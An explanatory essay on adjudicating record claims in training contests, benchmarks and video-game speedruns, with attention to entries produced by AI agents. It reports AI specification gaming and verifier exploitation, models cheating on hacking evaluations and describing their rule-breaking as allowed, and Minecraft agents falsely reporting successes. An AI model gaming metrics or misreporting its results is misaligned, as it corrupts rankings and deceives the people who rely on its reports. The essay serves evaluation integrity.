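# How competitions and leaderboards should judge record claims made by AI agents

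## What does a record claim assert, and what changes when an AI agent makes it?

A record claim states that an entry beats the best accepted result under a contest's rules. On 27 March 2026, a participant in Parameter Golf, OpenAI's public contest to train the best small language model, filed a record claim with an impossible score of 0.00000035 bits per byte. Lower is better, and honest entries scored about 1.1. GitHub's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's public queue of proposed entries, lists the claim among ordinary ones. The claim's title begins with "Record", it gives the score as an average over three runs, and its author ticked all eleven items on the checklist.

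Rejecting that claim takes no expertise. The same page of the queue also lists a claim of 1.0722, and it is much less obvious what an adjudicator (the moderator, organiser, jury or maintainer who decides whether a claim counts) would have to check before accepting it.

Claims like these appear in several kinds of contest. In game speedrunning, players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, and volunteer moderators judge their recordings. Training speedruns apply the same idea to machine learning. One of them, the NanoGPT speedrun, fixes how good a language model must become and ranks entrants by training time. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) describes this speedrun as a relative of OpenAI's contest of the same name, which fixed the size (16 MB for code and model together) and the training time (ten minutes on eight high-end processors) and ranked entrants by model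 quality. Kaggle hosts prediction contests, many with prize money, and usually settles them on a private leaderboard, a ranking on hidden data that entrants see only after the contest closes. Benchmark leaderboards rank AI systems by how many of a fixed set of tasks they complete. Solver libraries collect hard optimisation problems and list the best known solution for each, which is the best accepted answer so far and may not be the best possible. Prize contests pay entrants for reaching a stated goal. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran one called the AI Cyber Challenge for autonomous programs that find and repair software flaws.

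### How a language model gets a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. An organiser scores it by running it on held-out data, text that nobody may use for training, just as a teacher does not reuse homework questions in an exam. Held-out data need not be secret. Parameter Golf's entrants could download the held-out data, while Kaggle hides the part that decides the final ranking.

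Suppose the held-out text is "good dog", which is eight bytes long, with one byte for each letter and one for the space. The model splits the text into two tokens, "good" and " dog", and assigns them probabilities of 1/64 and 1/4. A token with probability *p* contributes −log₂ *p* bits, so these contribute 6 bits and 2 bits. The total is eight bits for eight bytes, or 1.0 bits per byte. Validation loss is the model's average prediction error on the same text, normally calculated per token with natural logarithms, which give a result in nats. Here it is (4.16 + 1.39) / 2, or about 2.77 nats per token.

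A second model might treat "good dog" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/256. Its loss per token is 5.55, twice the first model's, although it predicted the text equally well. Both models score 1.0 in bits per byte. Parameter Golf let entrants redesign their tokens, so it needed a metric (the number by which a contest ranks entries) that does not depend on how a model splits the text. Paudel and Sheshappanavar calculate bits per byte by dividing the loss in nats by ln 2 times the average number of bytes per token, which for the first model is 2.77 / (0.693 × 4).

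On this scale, the contest's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best pre-deadline entry that OpenAI verified scored 1.058. A score of 0.00000035 would mean one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, for every 2.9 million bytes of text, which is nearly the length of *War and Peace*.

Training also involves chance, because the program draws the model's starting values at random. A seed is the number that fixes those draws, and different seeds give slightly different results. In *Record*, Asukabot0 reported scores of 0.9576, 0.9581 and 0.9585 from three seeds for one Parameter Golf entry. If the record had been 0.9580, only the first run would have broken it.

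### Five assertions in one number

Anyone who claims a record asserts five things: the entry achieved the score, the score was not due to luck, the entry followed the rules, the result is new, and the credit is correctly assigned. Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, and evidence for one rarely helps much to establish another.

For the first, the easiest evidence to provide is a log of the run. Parameter Golf's rules, as documented on Mintlify, described complete logs as the primary means of verification and promised checks only for top entries. But a log is the entrant's own account. Reproduction, a fresh run by someone other than the entrant, is much stronger evidence, and OpenAI reports in *What Parameter Golf taught us* that it reproduced every entry on its record leaderboard. A result labeled "verified" may not have been reproduced. CodeSOTA's *SP8192 + QK-Gain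 5 + Legal Score-First TTT* (2026), a registry page for an accepted entry at 1.0828, carries the label "source verified" and the warning that "Verification is not the same as reproduction". The registry had checked where the figure came from, which does not imply that anyone had rerun the program. Some contests can skip the rerun because the answer is an object, such as a packing of shapes into a box, and the entrant can send a certificate, data that lets a simple program confirm the answer directly.

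Record claims need repeated runs because a single score can be partly luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a contest for coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write and run code over many steps with little or no human direction. One official score in the contest has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks out of 58. Teams could submit once a day, and two submissions of the same unchanged entry would commonly differ by a task or two, which may be enough to change places in a close ranking. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), repeated runs of one record differed by about 2% on each problem, because the winning program searches at random until its time runs out. Parameter Golf required a new record to win by at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to show the margin at p < 0.01, and it forbade trying thousands of seeds and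 quietly reporting the best.

Repeating a run doesn't show that an entry kept the rules. The three seeds that landed within 0.001 of each other belong to an entry that a reviewer later flagged as invalid, and the impossible claim was also a three-run average. An exploit, a way to get a better score without doing better at what the contest was meant to measure, reproduces very well. Somebody has to check the code against the rules, and sometimes the rules make the entrant responsible for this. Anyone who changed the tokens in Parameter Golf, where lower scores are better, had to prove the score calculation correct, because an error in counting bytes can lower the score without improving the model. For example, counting the eight bytes of "good dog" as sixteen would halve its score.

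Establishing that a record is new requires comparing it with every result accepted by a given date. OpenAI checked that each record entry beat the record standing when it was submitted. The comparison is harder in mathematics, because the best accepted result may be in a paper the entrant has never seen. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave 67 problems to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves programs by repeated mutation and selection. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. An entrant who did not know the literature could have mistaken any of those rediscoveries for a record.

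Assigning credit requires a reliable history of who did what, which platforms often lack. In the contest reviewed in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), 78 of 149 registered teams listed several usernames, but the platform tracked only individual accounts. Entries also build on other entries. In the write-up of its own contest, OpenAI praised one entry for combining the gains of two earlier submissions and "likely" a third, so even the organiser could not fully tell which submissions the entry had built on.

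### The metric and the goal

Contest organizers usually want something they cannot measure directly, such as a better way to train models or an agent that does useful work. They rank entries by a metric because the metric and the goal normally rise together. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized the point, saying that a measure no longer works well once people turn it into a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the ability it was built to detect.

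*Embedded Agency* adopts a division of Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. In the regressional form, the metric is an imperfect guide to the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone and gets tall players who are not the best ones. In the extremal form, optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its earlier correlation with the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, someone raises the metric in a way that does not affect the goal. In the adversarial form, other parties learn what the metric is and exploit the gap between it and the goal. A leaderboard can suffer from all four. Publishing its rules and scoring program, which fairness more or less requires, makes the adversarial form more likely.

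In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal. If very large discrepancies are not rare enough, optimisation can become counterproductive. Parameter Golf had a discrepancy of that size. Verified progress over the whole contest, from 1.2244 to 1.058, was 0.17 bits per byte, while the claim of 27 March claimed a reduction of more than 1. When gaps are that large, sorting by raw score puts the worst entries on top.

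In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In their example, the designers wanted a simulated robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the red block over. Better search makes the problem worse, they explain, because a strong optimiser finds the unintended solution that a slightly wrong specification allows, while a weak one may miss it and settle for something near the intended solution. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's search exploited similar flaws in the verifiers (the programs or procedures that check claims) used for mathematical problems. Some problems required a function to stay positive everywhere, but a verifier that tests only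 a finite set of points can pass a function that dips below zero between them.

The evidence on whether more capable AI systems cheat more often is mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that every model it tested on hacking tasks attempted to cheat, with no clear trend by capability. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models came across fewer planted opportunities to cheat than current ones and also used fewer of those they found. However, it covered only two older models, too few to establish a trend, and training methods changed along with capability. Contest organisers probably don't need to settle the question, because a single entrant who finds a loophole can compromise a public contest.

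### Tricks, exploits and fraud

Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to tell an ingenious solution from a gamed one, but contest organizers still have to make that distinction.

A permitted trick is an unexpected method that the rules allow. Parameter Golf's early entries scored text in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had almost no preceding text to use at the start of each block. Entrants switched to a sliding window, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of preceding text. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, this lowered the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total verified gain, without changing the model. The model really does predict better with more context, and the rules explicitly encouraged creative evaluation, so the switch was a permitted trick even if one could call it gaming.

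What counts as an exploit rather than a trick can change during a contest. In *Return to the Competition*, the entrant anthonymaio recounts that he published an article about his first score below 1.0 on the day the organisers banned the technique behind it. This was a retroactive ruling, meaning it applied a new or clarified rule to entries already submitted, and neither his code nor his honesty had changed that day.

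Fraud is a different matter because it depends on what someone knew. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) defines research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes honest error. A finding also requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. According to Foley & Lardner's *Research Misconduct*, a law firm's summary of the current rule, "recklessly" means with indifference to a known risk of one of those three things. These rules govern research, but the distinction carries over to contests, where an entrant can break a rule without committing fraud. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry to a benchmark of command-line tasks that had run with the wrong time limits. The entry's makers reran it with the correct limits and regained first place.

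There is no dependable way to tell what an agent knew. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying deceptive intent. When its researchers asked models about their own rule-breaking, the models called it wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed, perhaps from real misunderstanding. Their written reasoning often did not mention the act. Phan and colleagues also point out that looking up an existing proof is ordinary help in one assignment and cheating in another. Terminal-Bench avoids the problem by basing its penalties on who acted. Under its *leaderboard integrity update*, a task scores zero if the agent itself exploited a loophole, while an entry is removed from the leaderboard if its submitter altered the benchmark or gave the agent task-specific information. Neither penalty depends on what the agent intended. This seems the right approach for scores generally,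 because an exploit invalidates a result whatever the reason for it, and adjudicators can reserve the word "fraud" for people.

### What agents change

Record claims made the same five assertions, and people gamed scores, long before agents existed, but agents change the number of claims to be judged. OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions to Parameter Golf, sometimes hundreds in a day, and most submitters mentioned using agents. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 61 officially verified scores among 1,810 entries. They also set aside 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because test data had probably leaked. A few entrants can produce many of the claims. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge, attributes the low accuracy of two finalists mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few problems. That contest multiplied each team's points by its accuracy, so wrong claims lowered a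 team's score.

Trying many candidate solutions has become very cheap. One configuration in *AgentGA* (2026), a system that evolves solutions to data-science contests, ran 694 scored experiments across 16 competitions for $7.49 in model fees, about a cent each. AlphaEvolve can try far more candidates per model call, since a single call can produce a search program that then tries millions by itself. An entrant with that many attempts will find more real improvements, but also more lucky runs and more holes in the verifier. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the gap between metric and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the metric, whatever the optimiser intends. A scoring program that was reliable with a few hundred hobbyists may therefore fail once those hobbyists use agents.

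Ideas also spread faster among agents, including bad ones. In the quantum-circuit contest, the agents read earlier submissions and the accompanying notes before writing their own, as intended. OpenAI found that when an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. A reviewer's notes on GitHub (2026) record the same faulty pattern, word for word, in about ten Parameter Golf entries, whose agreement looked like independent confirmation but was one mistake repeated.

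An adjudicator who doubts a record claim normally asks the entrant, the person, team or agent in whose name the claim stands, why the method works and whether it touches anything it should not. A person who let an agent write the code may not know. Georgiev and colleagues admit that they could not easily interpret the search programs that AlphaEvolve evolved for them. Disclosing the use of AI helps only a little. One Parameter Golf participant, in a discussion on GitHub (2026), named three AI tools and described the work as "Human first, AI-assisted", which does not establish who had the idea or who checked it. Research regulation offers a partial model. In *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new definition of recklessness to make both supervisors and the researchers they oversee more accountable. A contest could hold whoever submits an agent's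 work accountable in the same way. Even if that person cannot explain the code, they can at least hand over the logs, rerun the entry and withdraw it.

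## How do video-game speedrunners verify records and decide which tricks are allowed?

Many speedrunning communities keep their records on speedrun.com, which hosts leaderboards for individual games. A runner submits a time and a video, and the claim joins a queue. The game's moderators then watch the video and either verify the run or reject it with a reason, according to the site's guide *Submitting a Speedrun*.

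The site leaves most decisions to each game's moderators, who are usually runners themselves. The February 2025 version of its *Moderation Rules* gives them 21 days to process a claim. They should watch all of a run that takes first place, but may check only a few short portions of a run with an unremarkable time. In highly competitive games, they may ask for further evidence, such as livestreams that show the player's skill over time or a long video of other attempts.

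Moderators ask whether the game's community finds the evidence for a run convincing. They presume neither innocence nor guilt, and they may reject a run without proving that anybody cheated. This puts the burden of proof on the claimant, which seems right for a record, because a runner whose claim fails loses a place on the leaderboard but can come back with better evidence.

The official time comes from the video, because people start and stop timer programs by hand and make small errors. Each category must define when a run starts and ends. Under ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* for the Legend of Zelda series, timing starts when the player creates a new save file and continues through saves and resets. Players may use extra save files only if they are empty, so nobody can bring in progress from an earlier session.

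Runners can also fake a recording by splicing, which means joining parts of different attempts and presenting them as one run. Under speedrun.com's *Site Rules* (April 2025 version), splicing usually leads to a ban. Moderators can listen for a skip in the music or look for a counter that jumps, and the site strongly recommends that runners record the game's sound. Emulators, programs that imitate a game console on a computer, need their own rules because they let a player save at any instant and retry from there, or advance the game one frame at a time. The site forbids those features in ordinary runs, along with outside tools that control the game or read its memory. It also warns runners that a method may be forbidden even if no written rule mentions it.

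Watching video takes time, so communities limit which runs need it. *Metroid Dread Leaderboard Governance Omnibus (2023-1)* (2023) describes one attempt to reduce the verifiers' workload, in which a run in the game's main category needs video only if it ranks in the top 30 and is faster than 90 minutes. Another game's *General Rules* require a live recording or a ghost file, the game's own record of the player's movements, for any run within 10% of the record. These communities accept some risk near the bottom of the leaderboard, where a false claim does little harm.

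Moderator independence is a weaker point, because moderators are generally allowed to verify their own runs, although some boards forbid it. As safeguards, the site prohibits favouritism and aims for three active moderators per board.

### Categories

A category is a separate ranking for runs with the same goal and restrictions. In "any%", the player only has to reach the end of the game. In "100%", the player must also complete most or all of the optional content. Super Mario 64 has categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars, because players kept finding ways to finish with fewer. A "glitchless" category excludes tricks that depend on programming errors, such as passing through a wall.

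Speedrunners settle many disputes by keeping separate categories, so nobody has to decide whether a trick is legitimate. A player who finds a glitch that skips half the game can set the any% record without displacing the glitchless record. Someone still has to decide what counts as a glitch. TASVideos, an archive of runs made with software tools, defines "glitchless" separately for each game together with that game's community, and advises authors to avoid any technique that feels like a glitch and raises questions.

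Every new table also divides the competition and gives moderators more to maintain, so a disputed technique doesn't always get one. The Metroid Dread community banned one shooting technique that uses turbo (automatic repeated button presses), but only on merged leaderboards that have no separate turbo-only table. Speedrun.com asks moderators to follow the consensus of a game's players and cautions that a 51–49 vote may not be a consensus.

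### The Minecraft case of 2020 and 2021

Even a video of a complete, unspliced run may not reveal that someone modified the game. In early October 2020, the YouTuber Dream livestreamed attempts at a Minecraft category in which every attempt starts in a new random world. To reach the final boss, a player needs up to twelve "eyes of ender", each made from an ender pearl and some blaze powder. The fastest way to get pearls is to trade gold with creatures called piglins, which give pearls in 20 of every 423 trades on average, or 4.73%. Blaze powder comes from rods, and a blaze has a 50% chance of dropping one when killed.

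In *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), the Minecraft Speedrunning Team's moderators calculated how often an unmodified game would produce the luck Dream had over six streams. He received pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 blazes, compared with expected numbers of about 12.4 and 152.5.

Each trade either yields pearls or doesn't, like the toss of a biased coin, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* trials is

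P(X = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

where *p* is the chance of success in one trial and C(*n*, *k*) counts the orders in which *k* successes can occur. With *n* = 262 and *p* = 0.0473, exactly 42 successes have a probability of about 4.2 × 10⁻¹². The moderators wanted the probability of luck at least this good, so they added the terms for 43, 44 and so on up to 262. The total is 5.65 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 177 billion. The same sum for the rods gives 8.79 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 114 billion.

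Those figures would be fair if somebody had chosen Dream and these six streams in advance, but a member of the community probably picked them because they looked lucky. Suppose a streak has odds of 1 in 100,000. Dream had streamed 11 times, which gives 66 possible series of one or more consecutive streams, so a thousand runners like him would provide 66,000 series. If the series were independent, such a streak would appear in at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^66,000, or about 48%, without anyone cheating.

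The moderators tried to overcorrect for this, in Dream's favour. A player may stop streaming after a lucky run, so they first imagined a malicious investigator who recalculates the odds after every trade and stops collecting data when the odds look worst for the player. They computed the probability that this investigator would find luck as extreme as Dream's within 262 trades. They then applied the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m* twice to the probability for the pearls, with *m* = 66 for the choice of streams and *m* = 1,000 for the choice of runner. They argued that the rods needed only the first correction, because people had examined them only after the pearls aroused suspicion.

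| Correction, applied cumulatively | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Worst possible stopping point | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Any series among 11 streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | not needed |
| Any of 1,000 runners | 1 in 1.2 million | not needed |

The corrections raised the estimated probability of the pearl luck by a factor of about 140,000. The moderators combined the two final probabilities by Fisher's method, which for two independent probabilities with product *q* gives *q*(1 − ln *q*), here 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁵. They then corrected for the remaining bias that an investigator might examine many kinds of random event and report only the most damning pair. Assuming ten kinds worth manipulating, they multiplied by 10 × 9 and got 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, about 1 in 7.5 trillion.

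A bug could also have produced improbable results, so the moderators read the game's code. They found that trades and blaze drops use separate random number generators, and that nothing in that version of the game resets the generator for trades. A bug would have had to affect both generators in Dream's favor and only for him, since other top runners had much lower rates.

The moderators rejected Dream's time of 19:24 and called it illegitimate "beyond any reasonable doubt", a higher standard than speedrun.com requires, in an announcement reposted as *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*. Dream denied cheating. On 13 December he posted his folder of mods (modifications to the game) and a list of those loaded during the run, according to Know Your Meme's *Dream Speedrun Cheating Controversy*. Ten days later he published an analysis by an astrophysicist he had hired, which put the odds between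 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. The moderators rejected that too, as Smith reported in *Dream’s report on cheating accusations rejected by Minecraft Speedrunning team*.

The hired expert's side then answered the moderators in *Agreements with and Counterarguments to Response of Critique of Dream Investigation Results*, a follow-up that Dream partly commissioned. The follow-up estimated a 1 in 100 million chance that any livestreaming speedrunner would have such luck, and accepted that the low odds were very strong arguments that Dream had cheated. The two sides' estimates still differed by a factor of 75,000, but the difference hardly affected the decision. The statistician Andrew Gelman shared the moderators' report in a blog post, *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), without checking it himself. In the comments he suggested that new data might help, perhaps from another speedrun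 under controlled conditions.

Dream conceded the facts in May 2021, after moderators had removed his older runs too. PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run* recounts his explanation. A developer had added higher drop rates to a mod for Dream's other videos, and Dream said he had not known that it affected his speedruns. He had discovered the truth a couple of months earlier and kept quiet to avoid more controversy. Logs had indicated that he was running nothing except a harmless support library, and they were wrong. (The article gives the moderators' finding as 1 in 177 billion, which is the uncorrected figure for pearls.)

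The statistics showed beyond serious doubt that the game was modified, but not whether Dream knew. The moderators could reject the run without settling whether he did.

### Donkey Kong and Trackmania

Video is also poor evidence of which machine produced the picture. Twin Galaxies, which has kept arcade records since the 1980s, listed Donkey Kong scores of more than a million points by the arcade player Billy Mitchell. In February 2018 Jeremy Young, a moderator of another Donkey Kong leaderboard, argued that Mitchell's tapes came from an emulator called MAME rather than an original arcade machine. He based this on the order in which parts of the picture appeared when a new level loaded. The difference matters because a player on an emulator can save and retry, and so assemble a score that nobody achieved in one sitting.

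In April 2018 Twin Galaxies concluded that two of Mitchell's taped scores did not come from unmodified original hardware. It removed all of his scores and banned him from its leaderboards, although it did not determine that he had used MAME. Mitchell sued for defamation, and the parties settled in January 2024. Twin Galaxies then restored his scores to its historical database, citing an expert's opinion that a faulty original machine could have produced the few disputed frames of videotape.

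Trackmania, a racing game, provides better evidence because its replay files can store the driver's inputs. In May 2021 donadigo, who had developed a tool-assistance program for the game, and the player Wirtual published an analysis of the inputs behind many leading times. Some files contained implausibly rapid bursts of steering changes. They concluded that the drivers had slowed the game down while playing. If someone taps a key ten times a second with the game at half speed, the file shows twenty taps per second of game time, but a video of the replay just looks like very precise driving. The best-known driver they accused was riolu, a leading competitor. Leaderboard administrators removed suspect records.

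### Proof by replay

A record claim at TASVideos is a file that lists which buttons to press in each frame. Players make these tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) with emulator features that speedrun.com forbids, working frame by frame and retrying from saved states. Given the same starting state and inputs, a suitable emulator produces the same game every time, so anyone can run the file and check whether it finishes the game in the claimed time.

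TASVideos accepts a run only if its file plays back correctly on an official release of an approved emulator. The site's *Guidelines for judges* instruct judges to watch the run from the file, because authors increasingly upload their own videos too. Authors must state any setting that affects playback. If a run depends on saved progress from an earlier game, the author must supply a second file that creates that progress from power-on.

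Judges can't tell from playback alone whether a trick should count. A glitch that skips most of a game may be a cheat code that the developers hid, so judges look for signs of one, such as a button sequence that works only on a pause screen. The surest check is to read the code that the game executes. If a run triggers the ending through a glitch, the judge can compare how the game behaves afterwards with how it behaves after a normal ending. TASVideos also forbids techniques that work only because of an emulation bug, and it lets a slower run that avoids the bug replace a faster one that uses it. Judges wait at least 72 hours before ruling, give the author a chance to respond, and publish their reasons. A judge who thinks a run can be improved should demonstrate it, for example with a short run of their own.

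TASVideos already accepts records found by automated search. One author on the site wanted to try far more moves in Arkanoid, a game about bouncing a ball into bricks, than an emulator could handle, so they rewrote the game's logic as a faster program and tested the copy by feeding it the inputs of an existing run. In *Submission #8297*, another Arkanoid entry, eien86 named the search program, JaffarPlus, and the 64-core computer that had explored about 1.3 million game states per second. The judge accepted this run, at 4:23.02, over an earlier one of 4:26.28, and placed it in the same class as any other tool-assisted record.

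The search program and the submitted file used different emulation software, so a run that depended on an error in the search would fail on playback. The judge also didn't have to ask how much of the run a person had devised, because everyone in that table uses tools and playing the file shows whether it finishes the game.

### Runs played by AI agents

Speedrunning has very few rules for AI agents. Speedrun.com's site-wide rules did not mention AI in early 2025, and there are few, if any, published rulings from 2025 or 2026 on agent-played runs. The site's ban on controlling a game with outside tools would exclude most agents by default, but individual communities can make exceptions.

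A recent Minecraft run illustrates what a moderator would face. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four Google DeepMind agents that defeated the final boss in 27 hours and 14 minutes, starting in a random world. The human record for a random world is under seven minutes, so the claim was to be the first autonomous completion of the whole game by AI agents. The server log records the final achievement, and the researchers kept all 2,783 programs the agents had run up to that point, none of which used a server command.

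The run would break speedrun.com's default rules anyway. Programs controlled the players and read the boss's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which a person cannot see on screen. The server also restarted six times. It resumes from the latest save after a failure, so a moderator would want to know whether the agents ever got a second try at something. The achievement is still real, and a separate category would let a community record it without comparing it to human times.

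The saved programs allow a thorough audit, but probably not a replay like those at TASVideos. In the version of Minecraft that Dream played, random numbers depend partly on the computer's clock. If the agents' newer version works the same way, running their programs again would produce different random events, and the game would soon diverge from the original. Organisers who want replayable evidence from agents therefore have to fix the seeds and record the starting state before the contest.

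Video would help less with these agents than it does with people, because the agents worked through text and the picture would not show what they had read. A streamed history of practice is also weak evidence, since an operator can change the agent between attempts or run it hundreds of times off camera. An adjudicator would have to count those hidden attempts when judging luck. The controlled repeat that Gelman suggested for Dream is much more practical with an agent. Faldor and colleagues estimate that the four players used about $520 of model time up to the win, at introductory list prices, so a second run would take about a day and a few hundred dollars. Agents could also submit far more runs than people do, and moderators of one Minecraft board have already apologised for leaving runs unchecked for 47 days.

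Dream's admission ended the factual dispute, but an adjudicator has to check an agent's account of its own run like any other output. During the Minecraft run, one agent's program falsely reported a success, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent reported coming back with twelve blaze powder one second after burning to death. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes, and the server log recorded the death.

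## How can an adjudicator tell a real improvement from luck?

The result of a training run depends partly on its seed, unlike a tool-assisted run, which plays back the same way every time. An adjudicator who sees a better number therefore has to work out whether the entry is better or the seed was lucky. The NanoGPT speedrun has had this problem since 2024. It ranks entrants by how long they take to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 nats per token on eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips.

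The first entry took 45 minutes. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, counted 77 records by March 2026, when the best time was 1.43 minutes. The gains have shrunk along with the times, and record 28 beat record 27 by only 0.3 seconds. When gains are that small, an adjudicator needs to know how much results vary by chance.

### What the speedrun's rules test

*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the contest's public code repository, sets three rules. In the late 2025 version, entrants must leave the training and validation text unchanged, reach a mean validation loss of 3.28 or lower, and avoid extra compiler settings, which can save a few seconds of training but greatly lengthen preparation. They may do anything else. To meet the loss target, the model must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first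 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text, so entrants may score the text in pieces of any length, as long as the result is still a valid probability.

Because losses vary from run to run, entrants must submit enough logs to show at p < 0.01 that their mean loss meets the target. The repository waives this requirement for entries that change only systems code, which determines how the chips carry out the calculations.

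An entry's true mean is the average loss it would get over an endless number of seeds. The p-value is the probability that an entry with a true mean of exactly 3.28, the target, would do at least this well by luck. To calculate it, an adjudicator first divides the gap between the target and the observed mean by the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of the number of runs. djdumpling, one of three Yale students behind a record claim of 81.2 seconds in May 2026, published figures for ten runs, with a mean loss of 3.27865 and a standard deviation of 0.00105. The standard error is 0.00033, so the mean is 4.1 standard errors below the target. This gives a p-value of about 0.0014, and the entry passes.

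djdumpling attaches this p-value to the improvement over the previous record's loss, but the figure fits the test against 3.28 instead. Ten runs of the previous record's code averaged 3.27941. The difference between the two means is 1.3 standard errors, which luck alone would produce about one time in ten. The claim doesn't depend on that difference, because the rules don't require a lower loss than the previous record's. It depends on the training time, for which the rules contain no significance test at all. Fortunately the times were much steadier than the losses. On the students' own machine the time fell from 80.40 to 79.85 seconds, a gap of more than seven standard errors. The baseline took 85.9 seconds on a different, rented machine, so an adjudicator should compare times only if they come from the same hardware.

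The previous record's code would have missed the p < 0.01 standard on those ten runs. Its true mean loss may well be below 3.28, but too close to 3.28 for ten runs to establish that. Entrants tend to end up this close to the threshold because they can use any spare margin in the loss to shorten the run.

### Records 21 to 25

Record 21 stood at 2.933 minutes in January 2025. The maintainer, Keller Jordan, then replaced the first ten training steps, which had been untimed, with a warm-up on dummy data. This added 0.85 seconds to the measured time. He also banned a compiler setting that saved about three seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Under the new rules, record 21 took 2.997 minutes. The increase of 3.84 seconds almost exactly matches the combined effect of the two changes.

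Without this re-timing, real improvements would have looked like failures until record 25, because records 22, 23 and 24 took 2.990, 2.979 and 2.966 minutes, all slower than the original time of 2.933. Jordan's table keeps the original time and labels the later ones as re-timings of the same record. This seems the right way to handle a rule change whenever someone can still run the old entry.

He re-timed record 21 again in May 2025 with a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, and got 3.014 minutes. At the same time, he changed some constants that affect rounding in the model's last layer. He expected a small improvement, and no rule required a test because this wasn't a record claim. The next records, 22 to 25, changed only systems code, so the waiver applied and their entrants didn't have to test the loss either.

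The holder of record 24 then ran statistical tests. Records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of about 3.281, slightly above the target, and records 22 and 25 were very likely above it too. Jordan acknowledged in *Modded-NanoGPT* that applying the rules strictly would mean rejecting all four. He upheld them anyway because the extra loss was most likely his own fault and each record could probably be repaired by changing the constants back.

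His first reason, that the entrants followed the rules and built on the code he gave them, is a good reason not to punish them. But by the contest's own standard, their loss was still too high to reach the target. A better defence is that all four entries shared the flaw with the version of record 21 that they had to beat, so the comparisons between them were still fair.

How much that matters depends on how much training time 0.001 nats represents. In djdumpling's tests, cutting 30 of 1,440 training steps saved 1.64 seconds out of 80 and raised the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, allowing an extra 0.001 of loss saves about half a percent of the training time, or roughly one second in a three-minute run. This is only a rough guide because the tests used a later version of the code. Records 22 to 25 gained 1.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 4.2 seconds, so the flaw was about as large as each of the three smallest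 gains. If a single entry had introduced it, most of that entry's gain could have come from stopping too early.

The second reason is a prediction that could have been checked quickly. Ten three-minute runs with the constants changed back would have taken about half an hour per record, plus compilation. In his note, Jordan calls the repair probable and reports no such rerun. Record 26 brought the loss back below 3.28, but with changes to the batches and the learning-rate schedule, so it didn't confirm his diagnosis. Upholding the records was defensible as a decision about credit, but wrong as a statement that the entries met the target. Labeling the entries in the table with their measured loss would have preserved the credit without implying that they met the target.

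The waiver is based on the theory that systems code can't affect what the model learns. METR gives another reason to distrust it. Station, an agent system credited alongside a person for record 72, found that the compiled program had silently ignored one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Given the spread between seeds that djdumpling measured, an entry with a true mean of 3.281 has almost no chance of passing an eight-run test at p < 0.01. Testing record 22 would have taken less than half an hour.

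### A threshold that agents cannot move

The AI company Prime Intellect built a stricter test after watching agents compete. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two coding agents on the speedrun's optimizer track. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and related settings. The entry that reaches a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's archive, *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, contains 10,428 training runs.

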